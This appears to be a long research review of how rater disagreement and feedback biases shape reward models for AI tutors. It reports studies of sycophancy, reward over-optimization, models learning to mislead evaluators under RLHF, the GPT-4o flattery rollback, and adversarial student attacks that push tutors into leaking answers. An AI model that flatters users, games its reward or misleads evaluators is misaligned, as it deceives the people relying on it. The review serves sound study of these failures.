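Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in two datasets of general chatbot comparisons reflected what raters wanted, not mistakes in rating. Early work on reward models had often treated disagreement as noise. Raters took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, unclear prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies to 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because the researchers' own agreement about the causes was only moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

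*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, describes how Sandri and colleagues classify the causes of disagreement as sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. A similar division is useful for judgements of teaching, where raters can disagree because of carelessness, an unclear question, different knowledge or different views of teaching. Any of these can split the vote when raters choose between a hint and a full solution to 3x + 5 = 20.

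A careless rater might overlook a wrong sign in the hint. The question might also be unclear, for example if raters are asked which reply is "better" without being told whether the aim is to finish tonight's homework or pass Friday's test. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) points out that even an expert wouldn't know what to do with an ambiguous item.

Teachers may disagree because they know different things about the subject or the student. One may recognize the faulty rule behind the answer 25/3, while another may know that the student has already failed four times. Two teachers with the same facts may still disagree if only one believes that beginners should see a worked example before trying a problem. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) argues that such differing judgements can be equally valid when there is no agreed right answer. This applies better to disagreements about what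 students should learn than to those about how they learn, because students' results could show that a view about how they learn is wrong.

| Source | Does training help? | Does a rubric help? | Do more raters help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Somewhat, especially if it screens out poor raters | Somewhat, as a checklist | Yes, if raters make independent mistakes |
| Unclear question | Yes | Yes | No |
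| Different knowledge | Yes for the subject, no for facts about the student | Only if it supplies what raters lack | Only if most raters have the knowledge |
| Different views of teaching | It can get raters to apply one view | It can specify one view | No, but they show the size of the split |

If each rater carelessly picks the wrong reply one time in five, a majority of five raters will be right 94% of the time. But if 60% of teachers favour the hint because of how they think students learn, a majority of five will choose it 68% of the time. A panel of several hundred would almost always choose it, though 40% of teachers would still disagree.

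*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends better instructions or a revised set of labels for both ambiguity and subjectivity. These tell raters what the developer meant by an ambiguous question, or whose view to apply when views differ. A developer can find out why raters disagree by asking them to judge the same pair again and explain their choice, because careless mistakes should often disappear the second time while considered views should remain.

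### What a split vote does to a reward model

If 60% of raters prefer the reply that gives a hint, a reward model that scores it higher will match the next rater 60% of the time, and no model can do better with the same information. If half the pairs in a dataset split 60 to 40 and the other half 90 to 10, the best possible accuracy on individual votes is 75%, so a score well below 100% may reflect disagreement among raters rather than a fault in the model. Carelessness also lowers the score. If raters pick the wrong reply by mistake one time in five, a model that is always right will match only 80% of their votes.

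Testing a model against majority votes raises this limit but makes it harder to estimate. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic-design comparisons with five raters per pair, estimates it as the average share of raters who sided with the majority, 0.741. It treats accuracy above 0.78 as a probable sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. However, each rater's own vote helps decide the majority, which inflates the average. Five raters tossing coins would average 0.69, so 0.741 is a poor measure of how much the raters agreed. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by using half the raters to estimate the limit and the other half to test the model.

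The limit depends on who the raters are and what information the model has, so recording hidden context could raise it. Petukhova and Kochmar's small tutoring reward model predicted human choices with 74% accuracy, but that result is hard to interpret without an estimate of the limit.

Labels on single qualities of a reply have a similar limit, but current grading models may fall short of it. In a competition that Kochmar and colleagues ran for more than 50 teams, the best system matched the human labels on mistake identification 88% of the time, while always answering yes would have scored 74%. When all three verdicts (yes, to some extent and no) counted equally, the best scores ranged from 58 out of 100 for guidance to 72 for mistake identification. Inconsistent labels may have lowered these scores somewhat, since the organizers' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.64 before they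 discussed their differences.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a reward model can identify divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether smaller reward gaps identified the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, their standard Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49. Training on every vote instead of the majority choice didn't help. A 60/40 split should produce a smaller gap than a unanimous vote, but the model has to predict from the text which new pairs will divide people.

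Models that predicted a spread of scores for each reply did somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.65, and predicted preferences about as accurately. The experiment used 2024 models and general chat, so newer tutoring models may do better. If they don't, training could push a tutor towards hints just as strongly where teachers are divided as where they all agree.

### Better measurement or one view imposed?

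High agreement after training may mean that raters have learned to measure something accurately. The rubric in *EduFair-Bench* settles several points on which sensible people could otherwise differ by accident. For example, asking "Can you go through your steps again?" doesn't count as identifying a mistake, because the question doesn't target the error. Asking a question and answering it in the same message doesn't count as setting the student a task. Teachers with quite different views on teaching could apply these definitions and reach the same labels.

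The workshops may also have made agreement higher than it would be with other raters and conversations. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues collected their final labels after finalizing the rubric, but they seem to have refined it on the same 180 turns. All three raters had also helped write it. A fairer test would have new teachers use the written rubric to label new conversations.

Alternatively, raters may agree because training taught them all to apply one view of teaching. When a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x = 2, Hazra and colleagues call it unsafe for the tutor to say that x = 5 and show the full derivation. A teacher who believes in worked examples might disagree, but raters had to match at least 80% of the researchers' reference labels in a trial round before they could start the main task. The kappa of 0.76 therefore shows that people can apply the definition consistently,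 but not that teachers in general accept it.

The way researchers settle disagreements between raters can also hide different views. In the study by Li and colleagues, the graduate students differed by one point on 11.2% of items. The researchers considered these differences probably random and had one person review each and decide the final mark. Some may have been random, but a reward model trained only on the final marks could not learn of any consistent disagreement between the two raters.

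Both readings can be true of the same rubric. Training can help raters label more accurately whether a tutor revealed a key step, because that is largely a factual matter. But the answer to whether the tutor should have revealed it depends on the student and on the rater's view of teaching. A developer could ask raters both questions and keep each rater's answer to the second. A teacher who thinks the student needed to see the step could then record that the tutor gave it away and still prefer the reply.

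## Studies of feedback bias: what raters reward besides the objective

When teachers split 60 to 40 over a hint, the developer can see that something needs explaining, but a bias that all the raters share gives no such sign. If nine raters in ten pick the longer of two equally good hints, their agreement is high and a reward model can predict their choices well, but those choices reflect a preference for length that has nothing to do with teaching.

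Adding raters cancels out the independent mistakes of inattentive evaluators, but it makes a shared preference more certain to win, whether that preference is a bias or a considered view of teaching. Raters would respond to a correction differently in the two cases. Those who chose a reply that wrongly praised a student's work, because praise is pleasant to read, would often change their choice if someone pointed out the error in the work, whereas a teacher who chose a full solution because she believes in worked examples would keep hers.

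### Length and teaching quality come apart

Training can amplify a pattern in the data even when raters judge only by teaching quality. In the invented example below, raters judge this way, and the difference in quality between two replies determines the log-odds of choosing one over the other. The training pairs include only the first three replies to the student who got 25/3.

| Reply | Words | Teaching quality | Learned reward |
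|---|---|---|---|
| "Not quite, try again" and little else | 10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vague hint | 40 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Good hint | 70 | 2 | 2.17 |
| Excellent hint, not in the data | 60 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Rambling lecture, not in the data | 310 | 0.5 | 5.42 |

In the training pairs, quality rises by one point for every 30 extra words. A reward model can therefore fit the raters' choices perfectly by scoring quality, dividing the number of words by 30, or taking any weighted average of the two. The last column weights the two equally. This reward model predicts that raters would choose the lecture over the excellent hint 95% of the time, but they would actually choose the hint 92% of the time.

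The damage depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward. If one in 100 of the model's replies is such a lecture and the rest are hints, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of four replies will get a lecture 4% of the time, and one who keeps the highest-scoring of 400 will get a lecture 98% of the time. This is reward over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising after the objective has stopped improving. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which people liked a model's replies less once its reward had passed a certain level.

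### Length in three datasets

Singhal and colleagues studied answer length at each stage of RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: long answers compared by people (WebGPT), Stack Exchange answers ranked by users' votes, and conversations with automatically generated labels (RLCD). They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

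| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after reinforcement learning | 100, then 230 | 203, then 257 | 59, then 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The labels favoured longer replies only slightly, but the reward models favoured them strongly, and the trained models got much of their extra reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer reply. They estimated the figures in the last row by comparing replies of similar length before and after training. The WebGPT figure is rough because few of the trained model's answers were as short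 as the originals. Even in a version that stayed closer to the starting model, only 15% of the gain came from anything other than length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The figures were equally close on the other two datasets. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model produced even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to fill the extra space with more descriptive text.

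### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In a test close to tutoring, they asked the assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, sometimes adding that the user had written, liked or disliked the text. Averaged over the three kinds of text, the assistants commented more positively when told that the user had written or liked the text, and more negatively when told that the user disliked it.

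The assistants also tended to defer to users who doubted a answer or suggested a wrong one. When a user questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

To test whether preference data contributed to this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the most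 predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated mistakes and deferred to users' answers less often. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so preference training wasn't the only cause.

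Sharma and colleagues then tested replies to 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation over the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the persuasive reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling the preferences of more people. That should help with misconceptions that most raters recognize, but when a misconception fools most raters, adding more of them makes a majority vote more likely to favour the wrong reply.

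Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five open families for one form of sycophancy, dropping an answer because a user objected. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped their answers, but every model with further training sometimes did. When the objection named another answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimization, so this result alone doesn't show that preference data cause the sycophancy.

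*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive it. This matters for teaching because "Great try!" before a correction may seem like flattery to one student and keep another from giving up.

### Confidence and hidden errors

Raters can also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group checked them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less.

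The researchers then told models to write either cautiously or assertively, and labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors the researchers found, and missed more of them in assertive replies. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, whereas crowdworkers found more in the cautious ones. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though better replies may sound more assertive.

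In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training exploits raters' weaknesses. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages, in two experiments with different reward models, and another to write programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering experiment and from 47% to 70% in the other. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

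Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code behind these results and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The acceptance rates may still show how people respond to a model that has exploited a faulty reward, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

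### What public preference datasets reward

Sharma and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from the comparisons. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a different method and found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one reply's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then expressed the difference in terms of 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature from examples, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when length was held constant.

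Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. Several of the preferences they found would matter for a tutor. In the table, HH-RLHF is the data Bai and colleagues collected, and LMArena is the later name of Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
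| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Presents things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

The features capture much of what a reward model learns, as predictions based on them achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. At least one active feature matched 60% of annotators' explanations for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features.

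Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Reddit users liked replies with a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them. A developer who mixes such datasets may cancel out a preference without noticing. Raters may also dislike something only because it is out of place. Replies that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, apparently because the topic had little to do with the prompts. Similarly, a reward model that learns raters' impatience with clarifying questions in ordinary chat could penalize those questions even when a student's error is still unclear.

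These results are correlations. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, including maths and coding, so the results describe general conversation better than they describe algebra lessons. But their method also works on unlabelled data. Before paying teachers to compare pairs of tutoring replies, a developer could check whether the replies in each pair differ in how much of the solution they reveal, and generate new pairs if they don't.

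### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

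Giving users' ratings more weight can make a flattering reply outscore a candid one. Suppose a candid reply gets 2 points from the main signal and none from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 1 point from the main signal and 1.5 from users' ratings. If users' ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the candid reply wins by 2 to 1.75. If both signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 2.5 to 2.

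OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied with sayings that celebrated hunger. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

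The model's results on OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had much of the same bias as the new reward towards replies that please users.

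OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, and a thumbs-up judges one reply rather than a pair. Still, the case is closer to tutoring than Sharma and colleagues' experiment, because ChatGPT's users rated replies to their own messages, as students would in a tutoring app. The crowdworkers in the experiment read about misconceptions they didn't hold.

### Labels made by language models

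Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove shared bias, because the model's own bias can affect every pair it labels. Among the datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, RLCD favoured longer replies most strongly, although no person had chosen between its replies. A language model wrote them under contrasting instructions, such as one to be unhelpful, and these instructions determined which reply was labelled as preferred.

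Tutoring experiments have found similar problems. In the work on correcting mistakes, GPT-5 graded its own tutoring replies far more leniently than another grading model did. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Pro preferred direct answers to answers that included self-checking. Using a judge from a different model family is a useful check, but models trained on similar data may share the same biases.

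### What the biases could do to a tutor

The table separates the likely effect of each bias on a tutor from what researchers have measured.

| Bias | Likely effect on a tutor | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Praise for wrong work, or giving up a correct point when the student objects | General assistants gave kinder comments when users said they had written or liked a text, including maths solutions |
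| Length | Long explanations that leave the student little to do | General models wrote much longer tutoring turns than Polygence's human tutors |
| Direct answers | A solution before the tutor has found the error | GPT-4o often leaked the answer in simulated tutoring conversations |
| Confidence | Errors that students and raters don't notice | Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text |

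The middle rows include measurements from tutoring, but those studies didn't test whether biased preference labels had caused the behaviour. The other two rows are inferences from studies of general text and assistants. The feedback test is the closest to tutoring because it included maths solutions, but nobody in it was trying to learn, and the assistants date from 2023.

Expert raters may be less susceptible to some of these biases. Google's LearnLM team found no clear relationship between the length of a tutor's replies and its reviewers' ratings. Students could be more susceptible, since a full explanation may make them feel they have learned something even when they haven't. Training pairs can also teach a bias that is roughly the opposite of flattery, as when the mistake-correcting tutor learned to question correct work.

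### Corrections and their results

Singhal and colleagues tried to control length in several ways, with mixed success. A direct penalty on length made training fail on two datasets. On the third, it shortened replies from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred the penalized model to the standard one only 44% of the time. Keeping the model closer to its starting point cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, and judges preferred its answers to those from standard RLHF 45% of the time. The judges' preference for longer replies may partly explain these losses.

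The researchers also balanced the data by discarding pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer reply won as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where answers became much shorter and judges preferred them to answers from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

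Adding pairs in which the losing reply belonged to a different prompt reduced the correlation on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without lowering the reward models' accuracy. Judges preferred the resulting models to standard RLHF models 49%, 58% and 44% of the time. A tutoring developer could pair a hint that fits the student's error with one meant for a different error, as one of the earlier feedback experiments did. If both hints are about the same length, length can't explain the choice.

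Asking raters separate questions has limited benefit. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed errors in assertive text even when their task was to look for errors. They also marked replies as factually wrong more often when the replies were written for a different prompt, although irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a rater's first impression affects every later answer. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators. The last suggestion fits the higher agreement in some of the studies of trained raters.

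Expert raters also need enough time. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, these readers misjudged more than 40% of its answers when given three minutes for each, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A teacher who compares two hints in a few seconds may do no better at spotting a subtle error in one of them.

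A developer can also change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. They used these scores to choose among replies from a model told to be sycophantic. This method selected truthful replies more often than the ordinary reward model did, but much less often than a perfect judge would.

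LMArena users strongly preferred replies that met harmful requests to replies that refused them. Movva and colleagues reversed the preference labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no measurable loss on other tests. A developer could search tutoring data in the same way for pairs in which raters preferred a direct answer to a useful question. A teacher would have to read the conversations before deciding which labels to reverse, because some of the students had probably already tried several times and needed the answer.

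## Observation: how tutors and general assistants behave with students

The biases in preference data suggest that an ordinary assistant will tend to explain at length and hand over solutions. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how often one did so in real conversations. It analyses 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to 203 students working on seven programming assignments in an AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The model's only system instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", so the replies show how it behaved without being told how to teach.

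### Help without teaching instructions

Lee and colleagues sorted the replies into five levels by how much of the work they left to the student.

| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant idea or the place of an error | 0.3% |
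| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution to the student's own task | 55.2% |

More than 95% of replies gave an explanation or a full solution. GPT-4o-mini also assigned these levels of help, and it tended to understate them. Two of the researchers labelled 300 replies and agreed 95% of the time. By their labels, about a third of the replies that the model had labelled as explanations were full solutions. If it mislabelled replies at the same rate throughout the logs, the true share of full solutions would be about 65%.

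The model was partly doing what students asked. By the paper's counts, it gave a full solution to 80% of requests to write something, such as code, but to only 40% of conceptual questions. It almost never answered either kind with a hint.

Students took three exams without access to the model, and the level of help they had received predicted little of the variation in their scores. For the first exam, a student's earlier marks and the kinds of messages she had sent explained 12% of the variation. Adding her average level of help raised this to 14%. The gain was about one percentage point for each of the other two exams, and none of the three gains was statistically significant.

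This is weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter. Nearly all the replies were explanations or solutions, so the logs contain hardly any students who mostly got hints. Nobody assigned the help at random either. A struggling student might have asked for more complete solutions and then done badly in the exam because she was already struggling.

*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) used the same logs to find out which kinds of reply came before progress. Another language model, Gemma 4, labelled the style of each reply and judged whether the student's next message continued productively, for instance by applying the reply or asking a meaningful follow-up question. Students continued productively after 82% of replies that checked their work, 77% of scaffolded hints and 63% of direct answers. Most other styles scored between 75% and 80%, and the overall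 association between reply style and productive continuation was weak.

Differences were larger when students were struggling. Among confused students debugging a program, 15% still had an unresolved problem after a direct answer, compared with 8% after other replies. But a direct answer can also settle a simple question and leave the student with nothing to continue. And a student who pastes in the model's code and moves to the next task could count as making progress.

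The two studies differ widely on how often the model hinted. Abrar and colleagues detected a scaffolded hint in 3,841 of 5,172 replies to students who seemed overloaded, while Lee and colleagues classed only 43 of all 14,637 replies as hints. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Lee and colleagues gave each reply a single level based on how much help it contained, whereas Abrar and colleagues recorded whether a reply contained a hint at all, so a long explanation that included a guiding question could count. A developer who reports that a tutor "gives hints" could be using either definition.

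### Tutors with instructions to guide

A teaching prompt can greatly change how much help a model gives. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* covers 10,235 programs that students submitted in an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a program failed a test, GPT-4 wrote feedback on it. The 2024 prompt told GPT-4 to act as a tutor, and a new prompt in 2025 told it to first pick out likely misconceptions from a list that instructors had written. The paper used GPT-4.1 to rate the feedback and to judge whether each sentence of it had influenced the student's next version of the program.

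| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that didn't reveal the answer | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Feedback that made the next step clear | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Sentences that students used (range over five assignments) | 64% to 74% | 81% to 86% |
| Used sentences that they applied correctly (same range) | 26% to 60% | 52% to 56% |

The two tutors received similar ratings for teaching quality, but students acted on much more of the second tutor's feedback. Some of that difference may be due to the students, since each tutor served a different year. The judge also had to infer from code changes whether a student had used a sentence of feedback, and the student might have made the same change without reading it.

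Feedback with good ratings was more likely to influence what students did next, but only slightly more likely to lead to a correct change. The clearest exception was feedback that revealed the answer, probably because students copied it. In 2024, students correctly applied 68% of the advice they used when the tutor had revealed the answer, and 51% when it hadn't. In 2025 the figures were 79% and 53%. If a developer built preference pairs by favouring whichever reply students applied correctly, replies that reveal answers would be preferred more often. The tutor could then learn to leak answers, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor did when its reward depended only on its simulated student's solutions.

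Students also rated 3,869 pieces of feedback. They were more likely to call feedback helpful when they had used it, but their ratings had no clear relation to whether the tutor had withheld the answer. The tutors revealed so few answers that a modest relation could have gone unnoticed. Still, these ratings would have provided little basis for training a reward model to score a hint above a solution.

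Other assistants have stuck less closely to a teaching role. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), judges found that ChatGPT gave an immediate solution in 21% of cases and a partial one in another 33%, even though the prompt described a teaching strategy. Gemini gave fewer immediate solutions than ChatGPT, and DeepSeek gave more. The study used small versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the figures may not hold for the companies' best models.

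MathTutorBench, a set of tests that Macina and colleagues published in 2025, measures mathematical expertise alongside understanding of students and the quality of scaffolding. Adak and colleagues report that models with higher problem-solving scores on it don't reliably have higher teaching scores. A school therefore can't choose a tutor by its maths scores, and a developer can't assume that training for correct answers will produce good hints. Training for teaching can also weaken other abilities. Adak and colleagues cite work by Sonkar and colleagues in which training on tutoring dialogues made models less factual and worse at reasoning.

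### When students insist

A student who gets a hint can ask for the answer again. The SafeTutors benchmark, by Hazra and colleagues, includes conversations in which the student gradually pushes the tutor towards bad teaching. It lists 11 categories of harm to learning, with 48 subtypes such as doing an assignment for the student or encouraging her to accept claims without checking them. The researchers used ordinary maths, physics and chemistry problems to generate 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, each aimed at one category. They tested 11 models on these, and three other models decided by majority vote whether the result was harmful.

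The table gives harm rates for the category closest to answer leakage, which covers helping students to avoid thinking or to outsource their work.

| Subject | GPT-5-mini, single question | GPT-5-mini, conversation | Qwen2.5-72B, single question | Qwen2.5-72B, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 16% | 76% | 67% | 76% |
| Chemistry | 26% | 81% | 81% | 72% |
| Maths | 50% | 90% | 81% | 92% |

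GPT-5-mini did far better than Qwen on single questions but about as badly as Qwen in conversations. A developer who tested only first replies would have thought GPT-5-mini was a much safer tutor. Hazra and colleagues write that every model exceeded a 60% harm rate in at least five categories on single questions, but their results show GPT-5-mini above that rate in no more than three categories for any subject.

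The paper's most striking figure, a rise in "pedagogical" harm from 17.7% to 77.8%, covers only harm in the student's relationship with the tutor. This category includes over-trust, dependence and emotional attachment. Averaged over all categories, harm rose by 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and by 11 in maths. The rate of misleading or false explanations fell from 61% to 12%.

Even the large increase doesn't prove that tutors get worse as a conversation goes on. The single questions and the conversations were different test items, and a longer conversation offers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each reply has a 17.7% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and one harmful reply is enough to fail the conversation. Then 69% of conversations with six replies would fail, even though the sixth reply was no more likely to be harmful than the first. The researchers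 also wrote every item to provoke a harmful reply, so the rates don't estimate how often tutors fail in ordinary lessons. Adak and colleagues cite more direct evidence of decline from another study, in which tutors told to match a student's proficiency drifted away from it over long conversations.

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested directly whether LLM tutors withhold answers. They gave tutors the correct answers to 240 maths word problems and told them to offer hints without revealing the answer. A simulated student then sent a series of prewritten messages that used various kinds of pressure to get the answer. The last column counts only the conversations in which the tutor revealed the answer.

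| Tutor | Further training as a tutor | Conversations with a leaked answer | Average turn of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 75% | 5.5 |
| TutorRL-7B | Reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 7.8 |
| MathDial-SFT | Imitation of tutoring dialogues | 67% | 5.9 |
| SocraticLM | Fine-tuning on Socratic dialogues | 64% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 46% | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 40% | 8.9 |

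Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the tutor TutorRL-7B with a penalty for leaking answers, which greatly reduced leakage in their own tests. In separate tests where the student kept pressing for the answer, it leaked about two turns later than the model it was trained from, but just as often. Although the two sets of tests used different problems and judges, the likely explanation is that the tutor was trained with a cooperative student and was never rewarded for refusing repeated requests.

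This is the clearest evidence so far that a tutor can behave well in training and lose the behaviour with a different kind of student. The developers of these tutors used imitation or outcome rewards, so it isn't evidence against preference data in particular. Preference pairs could have the same gap if they contained only polite first requests. A developer could add pairs in which the student has already asked several times and the preferred reply declines but offers a new, more specific hint.

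Some models followed the instruction much better. GPT-5 usually withheld the answer, though its hints sometimes made the answer too obvious. Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer about as readily as the smaller models did, so size alone doesn't explain GPT-5's result.

How often a tutor leaked the answer depended as much on the simulated student as on the tutor. When Zhao, Knežević and Käser prompted a language model to play a student trying to get the answer, it often dropped the role and solved the problem itself. With this student, Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor leaked the answer in only 14% of conversations. After they trained the student model to keep pressing for the answer, the same tutor leaked it in 82%. Tests with agreeable simulated students, which many tutoring experiments use, may therefore make tutors look far more reliable than they are. It is unknown how closely the trained student model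 resembles real teenagers doing homework.

The test also counts every disclosed answer as a failure. Zhao, Knežević and Käser limit their claims to settings such as homework and assessment, where a teacher doesn't want the answer given away, and acknowledge that a good tutor should judge when to reveal it. A student who says she has tried everything may be telling the truth, while another may send the same words to avoid the work. The tutor can't tell them apart, so training it to refuse more would make it wrongly refuse honest students more often.

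### How the companies build their study modes

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offered a version of its chatbot designed for learning. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that study mode used system instructions written with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly from students' feedback, and accepted that the model would sometimes behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

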